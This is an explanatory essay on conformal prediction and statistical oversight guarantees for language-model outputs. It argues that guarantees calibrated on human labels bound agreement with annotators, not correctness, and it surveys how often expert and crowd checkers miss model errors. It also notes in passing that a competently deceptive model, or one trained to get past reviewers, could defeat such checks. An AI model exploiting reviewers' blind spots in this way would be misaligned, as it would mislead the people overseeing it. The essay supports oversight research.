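# What statistical oversight guarantees mean when the human labels are unreliable

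## Calibrated guarantees and the labels they depend on

A statistical oversight guarantee is a bound, computed from a sample of human-labelled outputs, on how often an AI system's outputs are wrong. Most such guarantees come from conformal prediction, a family of methods that Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and their collaborators began to develop in the late 1990s. These methods are appealing largely because they need almost no assumptions about the AI system, and AI systems are now too complicated to analyse directly.

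Suppose a language model writes factual claims and gives each a confidence between 0 and 1. An engineer draws 500 claims at random, and people mark each one true or false. The engineer then picks a confidence threshold so that the claims above it are "90% correct". From then on, the system publishes only claims above the threshold. The 500 marked claims are the *calibration set*, and the 10% error the engineer accepts is the *target error rate*, written α.

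A guarantee of "90% correct" can mean several things. The simplest meaning concerns sets of labels and doesn't involve accepting or rejecting anything.

### Split conformal prediction

Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, set out the version that practitioners use most, split conformal prediction. ("Split" because the calibration cases are separate from the data that trained the model.) For each new case the procedure returns a set of labels, and the set contains the right label with probability at least 1−α. With 99 calibration claims and α = 0.1 it runs like this:

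1. Choose a score that measures how badly a label fits a case. A common choice is one minus the probability that the model gives to the label. If the model puts 0.8 on "true", then "true" scores 0.2 and "false" scores 0.8.
2. Compute the score of every calibration claim, using the label that people gave it. This yields 99 numbers.
3. Sort the numbers and take the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest as the threshold, where n is the number of calibration cases and the brackets mean "round up". Here 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. Suppose it is 0.7.
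4. For a new claim, put into the *prediction set* every label that scores 0.7 or less.

If the model gives a new claim a 0.9 probability of being true, the claim gets the set {true}. At 0.6, it gets {true, false}, which amounts to "can't tell".

The proof ranks the new claim's score, computed with its right label, together with the 99 calibration scores. If the new claim is drawn in the same way as the calibration claims, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, ties aside. The prediction set contains the right label exactly when that rank is 90 or lower, which has a 90% chance. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) shows that with n calibration claims the chance is ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉/(n+1), so it never falls below 1−α and never exceeds it by more than 1/(n+1). The "+1" counts the new claim. With 100 calibration claims, the 90th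 smallest score would give only 90/101, about 89.1%, so the formula uses the 91st. With fewer than nine calibration claims, no calibration score is high enough for α = 0.1, and the procedure has to return every label every time.

Nothing in this argument depends on the model being any good. A poor model produces large, uninformative sets, and the 90% still holds.

The argument does require *exchangeability*, meaning that the calibration cases and the new case are equally likely to have arrived in any order. Independent draws from one source satisfy this, as do random draws without replacement from a fixed pool. Calibrating on claims about geography and then deploying the system on tax law violates it. The new scores may then fall mostly in the high ranks, and the argument no longer supports the 90 in 100 figure.

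### Averages over cases, classes and calibration sets

The 90% is *marginal coverage*, an average over all cases, so it can hide poor coverage on some types of cases. Suppose that nine in ten of the model's claims are true. A procedure that returned {true} for everything would have 90% marginal coverage but miss every false claim, and those are the claims oversight most needs to catch.

*Class-conditional coverage* rules this out by requiring the rate to hold within each true class separately. Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of a medical classifier that should be 95% accurate both for patients with cancer and for patients without. To achieve this, the engineer computes one threshold from the calibration claims labelled true and another from those labelled false, then tests each candidate label against its own threshold. This requires more data, because at α = 0.1 the false class needs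 at least nine calibration cases of its own. A sample of 99 claims with one in ten false will barely supply them. Requiring 90% coverage for every individual case is too demanding. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove in their textbook that, when the features of cases vary continuously and without further assumptions, essentially no procedure that meets this requirement does better than one that ignores the case and returns all labels 90% of the time and none otherwise.

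The 90% is also an average over the calibration sets that the engineer might have drawn, which is easier to overlook. The engineer has only one. With 99 cases and no ties, long-run coverage varies between calibration sets according to a Beta(90, 10) distribution, with a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. An unlucky draw could leave the system at 85% for as long as it runs. Angelopoulos and Bates calculate that with 1,000 cases, coverage typically falls between 88% and 92%.

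Many papers therefore guarantee that, *with probability at least 1−δ*, the error rate is at most α. Here α limits the error rate on future cases, while δ limits the chance of drawing a calibration set so misleading that the error rate exceeds α. This guarantee requires a stricter threshold than the average form. With 99 calibration cases and δ = 0.05, the threshold is the 95th smallest score instead of the 90th. The guarantee also requires a stronger assumption, that the cases are independent draws from one distribution rather than merely exchangeable.

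### Average losses and accepted answers

Missing the right label is one kind of error, and often not the natural one. A system that marks tumour pixels on a scan can miss a few of them or most of them. *Risk control* handles this by bounding the average of a loss that the user defines. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, do it for any bounded loss that can only shrink as the output becomes more cautious. Let λ be the setting for caution, R̂(λ) the average loss on the n calibration cases, and B the largest possible loss. The rule is to take the smallest λ for which

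(n/(n+1)) · R̂(λ) + B/(n+1) ≤ α.

The second term gives the unseen case the largest possible loss. When the loss is 1 for a missed label and 0 otherwise, the rule reduces to conformal prediction. With 99 cases and α = 0.1, it allows nine misses in the calibration set, so the threshold is again the 90th smallest score. In a test on images of gut polyps, with 1,000 calibration images and a target of 10% missed pixels, the average miss rate over 1,000 random splits was 9.87%.

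The engineer with the 500 claims wants something else again. The system will publish some claims and withhold others, and what matters is the error rate among those it publishes. This is *selective acceptance*, or selective prediction. In the definition that *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) takes from earlier work by El-Yaniv, Wiener and Geifman, a selector answers when an uncertainty score is below a threshold and abstains otherwise, and the selective risk is the average loss given that the system answers. (That literature also uses "coverage" for the share of questions answered, which has nothing to do with the coverage of a prediction set. "Acceptance rate" avoids the muddle.)

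Set coverage does not bound selective risk. Suppose that, of 1,000 new claims, 600 get the set {true} and 400 get {true, false}. The 400 sets with both labels always contain the correct one, so if coverage is 90%, all 100 misses are among the other 600. A system that publishes those 600 claims is wrong about one in six of them.

Controlling the error rate among accepted answers is also harder, because loosening the threshold can raise or lower it. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, describe this with a running total. At α = 0.1, each correct acceptance subtracts 0.1 and each wrong one adds 0.9, so nine correct answers offset one mistake. The total rises and falls as the threshold loosens. If we choose the loosest threshold at which the calibration data still look acceptable, the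 error rate can exceed its target. Wang and colleagues construct a case of independent sampling in which this happens with one published version of the rule.

A more careful rule puts a confidence bound on the error rate. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) applies this rule to question answering. Suppose the error limit is 10%, 300 of the 500 claims pass some threshold, and people marked 20 of those 300 false, an observed error rate of 6.7%. The exact binomial upper bound at 95% confidence is just under 10%, so the threshold qualifies. With 25 marked false, the observed rate would be only 8.3%, but the bound would be above 10% and the threshold would fail. Trying many thresholds raises the chance that a bad one qualifies by luck, so Dong and Shinnou fix a list of K candidates before seeing any labels, require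 confidence 1−δ/K for each, and take the loosest that qualifies. Their theorem covers that procedure but not the more lenient algorithm they print, which tries every calibration score as a threshold and uses the full δ for each one.

Wang and colleagues' own repair gives a guarantee of the average form, bounding the ratio of expected accepted errors to expected acceptances, averaged over calibration sets. Dong and Shinnou's bound has the 1−δ form, so it holds with probability 1−δ for the particular threshold the engineer deploys. That is more useful to someone with a single calibration set and a single system to release.

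Applied systems already use both forms together. *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a layer that flags suspect passages in medical summaries written by a language model. One component keeps the average probability that a document contains an unflagged unsupported sentence at or below 15%. Another keeps, with 95% confidence, the average share of important omissions it fails to bring to a clinician's attention at or below 15%.

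### True labels and recorded labels

Every calculation so far has assumed that the labels are correct. Y denotes the *true label*, whether the claim is in fact correct, and Ỹ denotes the *recorded label*, what the annotator wrote down. Sesia, Wang and Tong (2024) use this notation in *Adaptive conformal classification with noisy labels* and observe that the standard proofs of coverage for Y assume that Y and Ỹ are always equal. The engineer's 500 marks are values of Ỹ, so the 90% figure applies to recorded labels. Y and Ỹ can differ in three ways, which call for different treatment.

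*Random label error* does not depend on the content of the case once the true label is given. In symbols, the recorded label Ỹ is independent of X given the true label Y, where X is everything observable about the case. An annotator who clicks the wrong button one time in fifty makes errors like this. Random errors can be much more common in one class than in another. Einbinder, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction is Robust to Label Noise*, consider both uniform flips and a pattern they describe as not uncommon in medicine, where abnormal cases are rare and annotators tend to record them as normal. The second pattern still counts as random if every abnormal case is equally likely to be mislabeled.

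*Systematic label error* recurs on recognisable kinds of cases. Suppose annotators check each claim with a quick web search. They will catch a false claim if the first page of results contradicts it, but they will tend to pass one that repeats a popular misconception or comes with a plausible citation. The chance of error then depends on X even among false claims, and a second annotator with the same habits will probably make the same mistakes.

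In the remaining cases competent people disagree because no single answer is right. "The film was a commercial failure" may be true against its budget and false against its later earnings. The annotators' labels Ỹ exist here, but a true label Y does not, at least until somebody sets a convention, so neither annotator is mistaken. Researchers often adopt a convention without much comment. Einbinder and colleagues use 10,000 images, each labelled by about 50 people, take the majority vote as the truth, and find that a single annotator departs from it on roughly 5% of images. Majority vote is a reasonable convention for pictures of cats and trucks, but it is only one of several possible choices for a diagnosis on which doctors hold different opinions.

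In practice, it is seldom clear which of these kinds a disagreement is. In the medical-summary work, Bedi and colleagues had two clinicians independently judge which important sentences a summary had left out. The clinicians' agreement, measured by F1 score (where 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.85 on hospital notes and 0.72 on consultation transcripts. Some of the disagreement must come from one clinician overlooking a sentence, and some from honest differences over what counts as important, but we can't tell from the scores how much comes from each. Bedi and colleagues state their guarantees with respect to the calibration labels, which come from a language model that they checked against these clinicians.

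Labels are most doubtful in *scalable oversight*. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines this as the ability to supervise models reliably, through labels, reward signals or critiques, in a way that keeps working after the models reach broadly human-level performance. The overseers lack some of the knowledge the task requires and have no straightforward way to be certain of their decisions. Methods meant to help them, such as having AI systems debate in front of a human judge, still end with a human label.

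## What a guarantee calibrated on human labels certifies

The ranking argument behind conformal prediction works as well with wrong labels as with right ones, as long as the new case would get its label in the same way as the calibration cases. If the recorded labels Ỹ go into the calibration scores, the argument ranks the new claim's score computed with *the label those annotators would have given it*. So the theorem reads

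P(Ỹ is in the prediction set) ≥ 1−α,

and the true label Y doesn't appear in it.

The same is true of accepted answers. If the engineer finds that annotators marked 20 of 300 claims false and computes a binomial upper bound from that count, the result bounds how often annotators would mark the published claims false. This is an *agreement guarantee*, which bounds how often the system's verdict differs from the recorded label, whereas a *correctness guarantee* bounds how often it differs from the true label. The two are identical when the labels are perfect, but otherwise getting from agreement to correctness requires information about the label errors that the calibration set alone doesn't contain.

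### Conformal factuality and its labels

Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, apply split conformal prediction to long answers. Their method deletes doubtful claims until the rest of the answer meets the target:

1. GPT-4 writes an answer and splits it into separate claims.
2. A scoring function rates each claim. The most promising one samples five more answers to the same question and counts how many of them contain the claim.
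3. Annotators mark the claims in each calibration answer. The engineer then finds that answer's lowest safe threshold, meaning the lowest cut-off at which, and above which, annotators accepted every surviving claim.
4. The engineer sorts these thresholds and takes the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest. With 25 calibration answers and α = 0.2, that is the 21st.
5. In each new answer, the system deletes the claims that score below this threshold and merges the rest into a text.

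With probability at least 1−α, the shortened answer contains no unsupported claims. An answer with one unsupported claim among ten therefore counts as a failure, and an empty answer counts as a success.

Whoever labels the data decides what "unsupported" means. Mohri and Hashimoto note that their theorem holds for any definition of support, whether domain experts, crowd workers or an automated checker apply it. They labelled the data themselves because they had found extensive errors in crowd workers' labels from earlier studies. They used 50 prompts from each of three datasets (biographies, search queries and maths problems) and checked facts on Google. They labelled each claim as factual, subjective, unverifiable or false, and counted factual and subjective claims as supported, so a biography that passes may still contain opinions. On the biographies, filtering raised the share of fully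 supported answers from about 25% to about 80% and kept around half of the claims.

A single missed error can greatly lower an answer's safe threshold. Suppose a biography has claims with scores of 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, and the claims scoring 4 and 1 are false. A careful annotator marks both as false, so the safe threshold lies just above 4. An annotator who finds the claim scoring 4 plausible marks only the claim scoring 1, and the threshold drops to just above 1. If this happens in enough calibration answers, the 21st smallest threshold falls too, and the system starts to publish similarly plausible falsehoods. The theorem still holds, because the same annotator wouldn't have marked those as false either.

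*Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (Cherian, Gibbs and Candès, 2024) uses labels from language models because it required far more than two people could produce by hand. For 8,516 biographies, a model checked each claim against retrieved Wikipedia passages. For medical questions, GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote the answers and also judged whether a reference answer substantiated each claim in them. Cherian and colleagues call these references "pseudo-ground-truth" because language models wrote many of them. In one component of the medical data, 201 of 1,077 questions had a gold-standard answer from a physician. The guarantee for the medical answers therefore bounds how often GPT-3.5-Turbo would find a claim that the reference doesn't substantiate.

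Cherian and colleagues made a real advance in method. They showed that a single threshold gives much less protection on obscure subjects than on famous ones, and they made the guarantee hold within groups of prompts. They also let the guaranteed level vary from prompt to prompt. For a question about shingles vaccination, a 90% guarantee required deleting nearly the whole answer, while a 63% guarantee kept almost all of it.

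Later work has mostly improved the filter or relaxed the sampling assumption. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (Noh, Lee et al., 2026) combines scores from several language models and calibrates each group separately, which keeps substantially more of the true claims at the same target. *CoFact* (Hu, Zhang et al.) reweights the calibration data as the mix of user prompts changes, and bounds the gap between the actual hallucination rate and α. For reasoning, *coherent factuality* requires that the filter keep the earlier steps that each surviving step depends on. As *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) points out, this assumes that someone can supply the correct map of which steps depend on which, and that map is a label that can also be wrong.

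In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-Based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) replaced some of the true claims in test answers with plausible false ones, and the share of fully factual answers fell well below the target. Adding the right proportion of such claims to the calibration set brought the share back to the target, but the filter then left many more answers empty. Their labels came from gpt-5-nano. On a sample of 200 claims, it agreed with two graduate students 76.5% and 77.0% of the time, and the students agreed with each other 73.0% of the time. Chen and colleagues take this as support for labelling with the model, which is fair if the alternative is one student. But if each claim is either true or false, the students' disagreement on 27% of claims means that their error rates average at least 13.5%, above the 10% that many of these guarantees allow.

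### Selective judging promises agreement openly

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024; presented at ICLR 2025) states the limitation in its subtitle, which promises "provable guarantees for human agreement". The system uses language models as judges. The judge predicts which of two responses to a prompt people would prefer, or abstains if its confidence is below a threshold λ. The recorded label is the majority choice of the human annotators. The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1−δ over the calibration set, the judge agrees with this label on at least 1−α of the cases it doesn't abstain on.

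To find λ, the engineer starts at a very high confidence threshold, such as 0.999, and counts how often the judge disagrees with the human label on calibration cases above it. The engineer uses this count to compute an exact binomial upper bound on the disagreement rate, then lowers the threshold step by step, recomputing the bound each time, until the bound exceeds α. The last threshold that passed becomes λ. Dong and Shinnou had to divide δ among their K candidate thresholds, but here every test can use the full δ. The search can accept a threshold whose true disagreement rate exceeds α only if the first such threshold it tests passes, which happens with probability at most δ. At α = δ = 0.1, a threshold needs at least 22 calibration cases above it to pass, even if the judge agrees with the humans on all of them.

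In the summarisation test, the judge compares two summaries of the same post. Mistral-7B, a small and cheap model, judges first, and the system passes the case to GPT-3.5 and then GPT-4 if confidence is too low. Jung and colleagues used 500 calibration cases with δ = 0.1 and repeated the experiment on 1,000 random splits of the data. At a target of 90% agreement, the system judged 55.7% of cases and met the target in 90.8% of runs, close to the 90% minimum that δ = 0.1 implies. GPT-4 never reached 90% agreement when it judged every case. They also tried GPT-4 with a threshold based only on the observed disagreement rate, without a confidence bound. It judged slightly more cases, 57.7%, but met the target in only 47.5% of runs.

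For preferences, an agreement guarantee is arguably the right thing to want. If the question is which summary people like better, the majority's choice is about as close to a true label as anyone can get. (Even here the details matter. Both datasets in the paper's chatbot tests come with a single annotation per case, so "human agreement" there means agreement with one person.)

Relying on human agreement is sensible for matters of taste, but people also agree on factual claims when they share a misconception, and a judge tuned to predict human agreement would be confident in those cases. One of the paper's checks suggests that its system does tend to judge cases where people agree. On chatbot conversations, Jung and colleagues collected three to five annotations per case and measured the share of annotators who sided with the majority. It averaged 90.2% on the cases the system judged and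 81.5% on those where it abstained.

Later papers also measure success by agreement with human labels. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) improves the confidence estimate and counts a run as successful if agreement with those labels reaches the target. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) extends the guarantee from pairs to larger sets of candidates by first building a shortlist that probably contains the response people prefer.

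*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) addresses factual questions. Its judge decides whether an answer is correct, and searches the web when its confidence is low. On one set of search questions, with a 20% error target, web search raised the share of answers that an 8-billion-parameter judge could rule on from 7% to 82%. Each calibration label records whether the answer matches the dataset's reference answer, and in the main results another language model decides whether it does. The guarantee is therefore again about agreement, here with a model using an answer key instead of a human annotator. These labels may well be closer to the truth than a crowd worker's opinion, but the theorem doesn't establish how close they are.

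### The worst-case bound

How far apart can agreement and correctness be? Among accepted cases, let d be the share where the verdict differs from the recorded label, e the share where the verdict is wrong, and η_A the share where the recorded label is wrong. Whenever a verdict is wrong, either it differs from the recorded label or the recorded label is wrong too. So e ≤ d + η_A. The same argument with the roles exchanged gives d ≤ e + η_A, and together

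|e − d| ≤ η_A.

An engineer is more likely to know η, the label error rate over *all* cases. If the system accepts a share a of the cases, η_A can be as large as η/a, because every label error may fall among the accepted cases. Suppose the system accepts 55.7% of cases, as in the summarisation test, and 5% of all labels are wrong, a figure chosen only for illustration. Then η/a = 0.05/0.557, or about 9%, so a guarantee of 90% agreement would support a guarantee of only 81% correctness. If the label errors were spread evenly over accepted and rejected cases, it would support 85%.

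For true-or-false verdicts, a label error that *matches* the system's verdict hides a mistake, because both are wrong, while a label error that *contradicts* the verdict makes a correct verdict look wrong. The wrong-verdict rate e is therefore d, plus the share of accepted cases with matching errors, minus the share with contradicting ones. The full 9-point loss occurs only if every label error falls on an accepted case and matches the verdict. That is extreme, but errors can cluster this way because models learn from text that people wrote and often from ratings that people gave. A common misconception can therefore make a model confident in a wrong verdict and lead the annotator to agree with it.

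The bound also gets weaker as the system accepts fewer cases. If it accepts only 10% of cases, the same 5% of wrong labels could put the measured error rate on those cases off by 50 percentage points. Raising the threshold reduces the number of accepted answers that annotators would reject, but the remaining answers may still be the ones where annotators are easiest to fool.

For conformal factuality, the relevant error rate is the rate per answer. Suppose that 2% of the claims that survive filtering are false although the annotators accepted them. If each answer keeps ten claims and the errors are independent, about 18% of answers contain at least one such claim. A guarantee that 90% of answers are free of false claims allows only 10%, so it doesn't hold.

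### The miss-rate formula

The worst-case bound assumes that every label error is harmful. We can get a sharper result for a system that publishes claims as true if we know two rates among the accepted claims, the miss rate m (the share of false claims labeled true) and the false-alarm rate f (the share of true claims labeled false).

Let r be the share of accepted claims that are truly false, and L the share that annotators record as false. Claims recorded as false come from two sources. Annotators catch a share 1−m of the false claims, which contributes r(1−m), and wrongly reject a share f of the true ones, which contributes (1−r)f. So

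L = r(1−m) + (1−r)f,

and solving for r gives

r = (L − f) / (1 − m − f).

The guarantee keeps L at or below α. As long as m + f is less than 1, r rises with L, so r is largest when L = α. The table below shows the resulting counts for a 90% guarantee (L = α = 0.10) and 1,000 accepted claims, of which annotators record 100 as false.

| Miss rate m | False-alarm rate f | Truly false share r | False claims per 1,000 | Of these, recorded as true |
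|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.02 | 11.8% | 118 | 35 |
| 0.6 | 0.02 | 21% | 211 | 126 |
| 0.9 | 0.02 | 100% | 1,000 | 900 |
| 0.3 | 0.10 | 0% | 0 | 0 |

In the third row, every accepted claim can be false while the system meets its 90% target, because annotators who catch only one false claim in ten will label just 100 of 1,000 false claims as false. In the last row, all 100 rejections are false alarms and every published claim is true. The guarantee is the same in all four rows, and the calibration data can look the same too.

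The guarantee overstates safety when r is greater than L. Rearranging the formula, with m + f below 1, this happens when

L·m > f(1−L).

If r were equal to L, the left side would be the share of accepted claims whose errors annotators miss, and the right side would be the share they wrongly reject. At L = 0.10, the condition holds when m is more than nine times f. With f = 0.02, any miss rate above 18% makes the system look safer than it is. With f = 0.10, m would have to exceed 0.9, but the requirement that m + f be below 1 rules that out.

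When annotators flip labels blindly, m equals f and the condition reduces to L > 1/2, so symmetric errors make a guarantee with a target below 50% too strict, never too optimistic. Atabuzzaman, Alexander and Thomas (2026) tested this in *IntroConformal* on claims that a vision-language model made about photographs. They flipped a random 5%, 10% or 15% of the calibration labels, recalibrated, and measured the error rate against the unflipped labels. The error rate was 5.4% with no flips, counting answers with every claim removed as error-free, and fell to 1.2%, 0.1% and below 0.1% as more labels were flipped. The answers also became less useful, as the share that lost every claim rose from 25% to 53.5%, 67.8% and 77.1%.

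L is a weighted average of f and 1−m, so it can't go below f, however good the system is. If annotators wrongly reject 5% of true claims, they will mark at least 5% of any set of claims as false. No threshold can bring that rate down to 3%, so the system can meet a 3% target only by publishing little or nothing.

Atabuzzaman and colleagues state that their guarantee is relative to the calibration labels, not to human ground truth, and warn that systematic bias in the labels could lead to a permissive threshold. This experiment therefore shouldn't be read as showing that label errors are harmless. GPT-5.4 produced the labels for two of their three tasks, and it agreed with a single human reviewer on 86% of 372 claims. That figure combines misses and false alarms, which push r in opposite directions, so we can't tell from it whether the guarantee is too optimistic or too strict.

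The values of m and f in the formula must also be the rates *among accepted claims*, which can differ greatly from the overall rates. Suppose a set of claims contains 200 false ones and annotators miss 40 of them, an overall miss rate of 20%. The system withholds 150 of the false claims, mostly clumsy ones that annotators also catch, and publishes the other 50. If 35 of the 40 misses are among those 50, the formula should use a miss rate of 70%. With L = 0.10 and f = 0.02, using 20% would imply that at most 10.3% of published claims are false, when the correct upper bound is 28.6%. Later sections cover how large m and f are for hard claims, and how well the formula works as an estimator when they are uncertain.

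### The abstention floor

Label errors can also mislead an engineer before any calibration takes place, at the point of deciding whether a target is achievable. Let μ be the *base error rate*, the share of all the model's answers that are wrong before any filtering. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, shows that if μ is above α, any method that keeps the error rate among accepted answers at or below α must abstain on at least

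(μ − α) / (1 − α)

of cases. The proof is short. If the system accepts a share p of the cases, at most αp of all cases are accepted errors. The withheld cases can contain at most 1−p more errors, which happens if every one of them is wrong. So μ ≤ αp + (1−p), and solving for p gives the floor. Reaching it would take a confidence score that ranks every accepted answer's correctness perfectly, withholding only wrong answers, so real systems abstain more.

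Kotte measured a base error μ of 0.24 for a 72-billion-parameter model and 0.42 for a 3-billion-parameter model on a task of picking out names in news text. At α = 0.10, the floors are 15.6% and 35.6%. Kotte advises measuring μ on held-out data first and running a calibration procedure only if the floor is tolerable.

The advice is good, but the engineer measures μ with labels. By the same reasoning as in the miss-rate formula, the base error that annotators record is μ(1−m) + (1−μ)f, where m and f are now the rates over all answers. If a model's true base error is 42%, and lenient annotators miss 60% of wrong answers and never reject a right one, they record an error rate of 16.8%, which gives an abstention floor of 7.6%. A hospital willing to leave one question in five unanswered would go ahead, although any system that really achieved 90% correctness would have to leave more than one in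 three unanswered. With a true base error of 24%, the same annotators record 9.6%, so a system that publishes everything appears to meet the target while 24% of its answers are wrong.

Strict labels distort the floor in the opposite direction, making it look too high. In Kotte's question-answering tests, an answer counts as right only if it exactly matches a reference answer. On one set of search questions, this gives an average base error of 80% and a floor of 78%. Some of the answers marked wrong are probably correct but worded differently. If so, the true floor is lower, and a target below 78% may be achievable.

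## How often human labels of hard claims are wrong

Using the miss-rate formula requires measuring m and f on claims whose reference labels are better than the labels under test. For hard claims, such references are slow and expensive to produce. The few recent studies that have done this measured miss rates from about 2% for short computer programs to about 60% for questions on medicine and law. People usually accept a larger share of the false claims than they reject of the true ones.

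### Experts checking flawed answers

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) collects sound and flawed long written answers to difficult questions, with the errors marked by experts. For several datasets, it also scores another expert's judgments against those marks, which gives m and f directly.

The hardest material was a set of 319 multiple-choice medical exam questions, which Recchia and colleagues chose so that GPT-4 got 80% wrong according to the answer key. Two clinicians answered each question and assessed GPT-4's written answer. They could search online, and reported spending a median of 29 minutes per question. The researchers kept the 222 questions on which at least one of the two clinicians matched the key. Other clinicians, working alone, then judged whether GPT-4's answers were correct. They accepted 89 of the 160 wrong answers and rejected 5 of the 62 correct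 ones, so 61% of the 146 answers they accepted were wrong.

| Material judged | Who judged it | Reference | Miss rate m | False-alarm rate f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's answers to medical exam questions | One clinician | Exam key, matched by at least one of two clinicians | 56% | 8% |
| Sentences in legal arguments | One lawyer | Three lawyers | 18% | 4% |
| Sentences in arguments about Lojban, an invented language | One expert | Two experienced speakers | 13% | 1% |
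| Sentences in arguments about surgery | Majority of three clinicians | Two clinicians | 10% | 9% |
| Short Python programs | One programmer | Another programmer | 2% | 1% |

In every row m is higher than f, although the gaps for surgery and Python are too small to mean much. The Python rates are low partly because programmers had to support their labels with evidence. To call a program wrong, they had to supply an input on which it fails, and to call it right, they had to supply four test cases that it passes. Few factual claims can be checked this way.

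The rates for law, Lojban and surgery probably understate how often labels are wrong in ordinary use, because Recchia and colleagues scored only the sentences on which the reference experts agreed. This excluded about one sentence in five for law and surgery, and about one in six for Lojban, and a single expert would most likely go wrong on those sentences. The medical rate is too high as an estimate for medical answers in general, because GPT-4 had got most of the questions wrong. None of the flawed answers came from a model trained to get past reviewers, and such training could raise m further.

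A high miss rate doesn't by itself make a guarantee too optimistic. Suppose clinicians like these record 10% of a system's accepted answers as wrong. With a miss rate m of 56% and a false-alarm rate f of 8%, the miss-rate formula gives a true share of wrong answers of about 5%, because most of the recorded errors are false alarms. But f is estimated from five mistaken rejections, and its 95% interval runs from about 1% to 15%. The true share would be about 20% if f were 1%, while at 15% false alarms alone would exceed the 10% recorded.

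Some correct rejections also seem to rest on mistaken reasons. The clinicians rejected 44% of flawed medical answers, but on a set of 125 flawed answers they identified the same error as the reference only 34% of the time. A Claude model judged whether the descriptions matched. Programmers did worse on arguments that reached the right verdict about a program through faulty reasoning. A second programmer's explanation of the flaw matched the first's 26% of the time.

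### Checking a model that is usually right

Many people who label AI outputs aren't experts, and they often know that the system is usually right. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested people under these conditions in two experiments.

In the first, 192 people recruited online each answered four two-option questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban grammar. They gave a first guess, questioned GPT-3.5 about the problem in a chat window, and then gave a final probability for each option. The model had answered three of each person's four questions correctly when asked directly beforehand.

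The participants' first guesses were right 55% of the time and their final answers 71% of the time. Copying the model would have scored 75%. The reason becomes clear if we split the cases. The model was wrong in 192 of them, and participants ended up right in 72 of those, so m was about 62%. It was right in the other 576, and the overall accuracy implies that participants got about 103 of those wrong, so f was about 18%. They fixed 72 of the model's mistakes and added about 103 of their own. (An exact 50–50 answer counts as wrong, so both rates may be slightly too high.)

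The 72 successes overstate how well people can check a model. In 20 of them, GPT-3.5 argued for the correct answer during the chat, despite having chosen the wrong one earlier. In 40, participants caught the model contradicting itself, pieced together the answer from several questions, or both. Recchia and colleagues point out that looking for contradictions would not work well against a model that is consistently wrong or competently deceptive.

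Half of the participants first read arguments that the model had written for both options. The arguments did not significantly improve accuracy overall, although in an exploratory analysis the participants who read them did better when the model was wrong.

In the second experiment, which gave people more time and better tools, Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each. For each question, the freelancers gave an initial probability, read GPT-4's reasoned answer, gave a second probability, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. GPT-4's answers were again right 75% of the time. The freelancers scored 74%, or 73% if they also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

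Their research made them more confident in GPT-4's answer on average, even when that answer was wrong. This also happened in a second wave of the experiment, which paid $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for, favour and remember information that supports existing beliefs. A long wrong answer usually contains many correct statements. For example, a legal answer may describe a real rule accurately but misapply it. Someone who looks up the rule finds the description correct and trusts the conclusion more.

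The data fit this account, but GPT-4 may instead have been wrong on exactly those questions where the web is misleading. Research would then have pushed people towards the wrong answer whether or not they had seen GPT-4's. A comparison group of ten people researched the same questions without any AI answer and also averaged 73%. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people in the main experiment, and two others scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to show which explanation is right.

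Either way, extra checking time doesn't reliably lower m. The errors are also likely to be systematic, because people who read the same persuasive answer tend to reach the same verdict.

These results look worse than those of Bowman and colleagues, who found that people working with a language model did better than either people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the earlier data and found that, on exam-style knowledge questions, participants sent the model an average of 4.5 messages when their final answer was right and 5.6 when it was wrong. The gap was larger in a replication, at 3.6 against 5.8. This suggests that many people answered from their own knowledge when they could and otherwise accepted the model's answer. That strategy raises accuracy if people know things the model doesn't, but it doesn't require them to spot the model's mistakes, and it helps less as models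 learn more.

The message counts are weak evidence, because harder questions probably lead to longer conversations anyway. On the reading-comprehension questions in the same study, Recchia and colleagues found no such relationship. The version published a year later, *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), says that deferring in this way "likely contributed" to the earlier success. It adds that its own null results concern only the simple methods it tested and are little evidence about the promise of scalable oversight in general.

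### The effect of a proposed label

A suggested answer can sway people even on much easier tasks. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) relabelled four image collections that researchers use to train and test object detectors. At least 11 people chose a class for each outlined object, and they were shown a suggested class. For a small sample, Penquitt and colleagues also collected answers without a suggestion.

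Showing people a proposed class raised the share who chose it by 16.8 percentage points for kitchen objects, 4.5 points for animals, 7.0 points in a second collection of everyday photographs, and 6.1 points in one set of street scenes. In the other set of street scenes, the share fell by 1.8 points. Penquitt and colleagues think the effect depends on how ambiguous the objects look and how distinct the classes are. After they applied a statistical correction, the increase for kitchen objects was 7.2 points.

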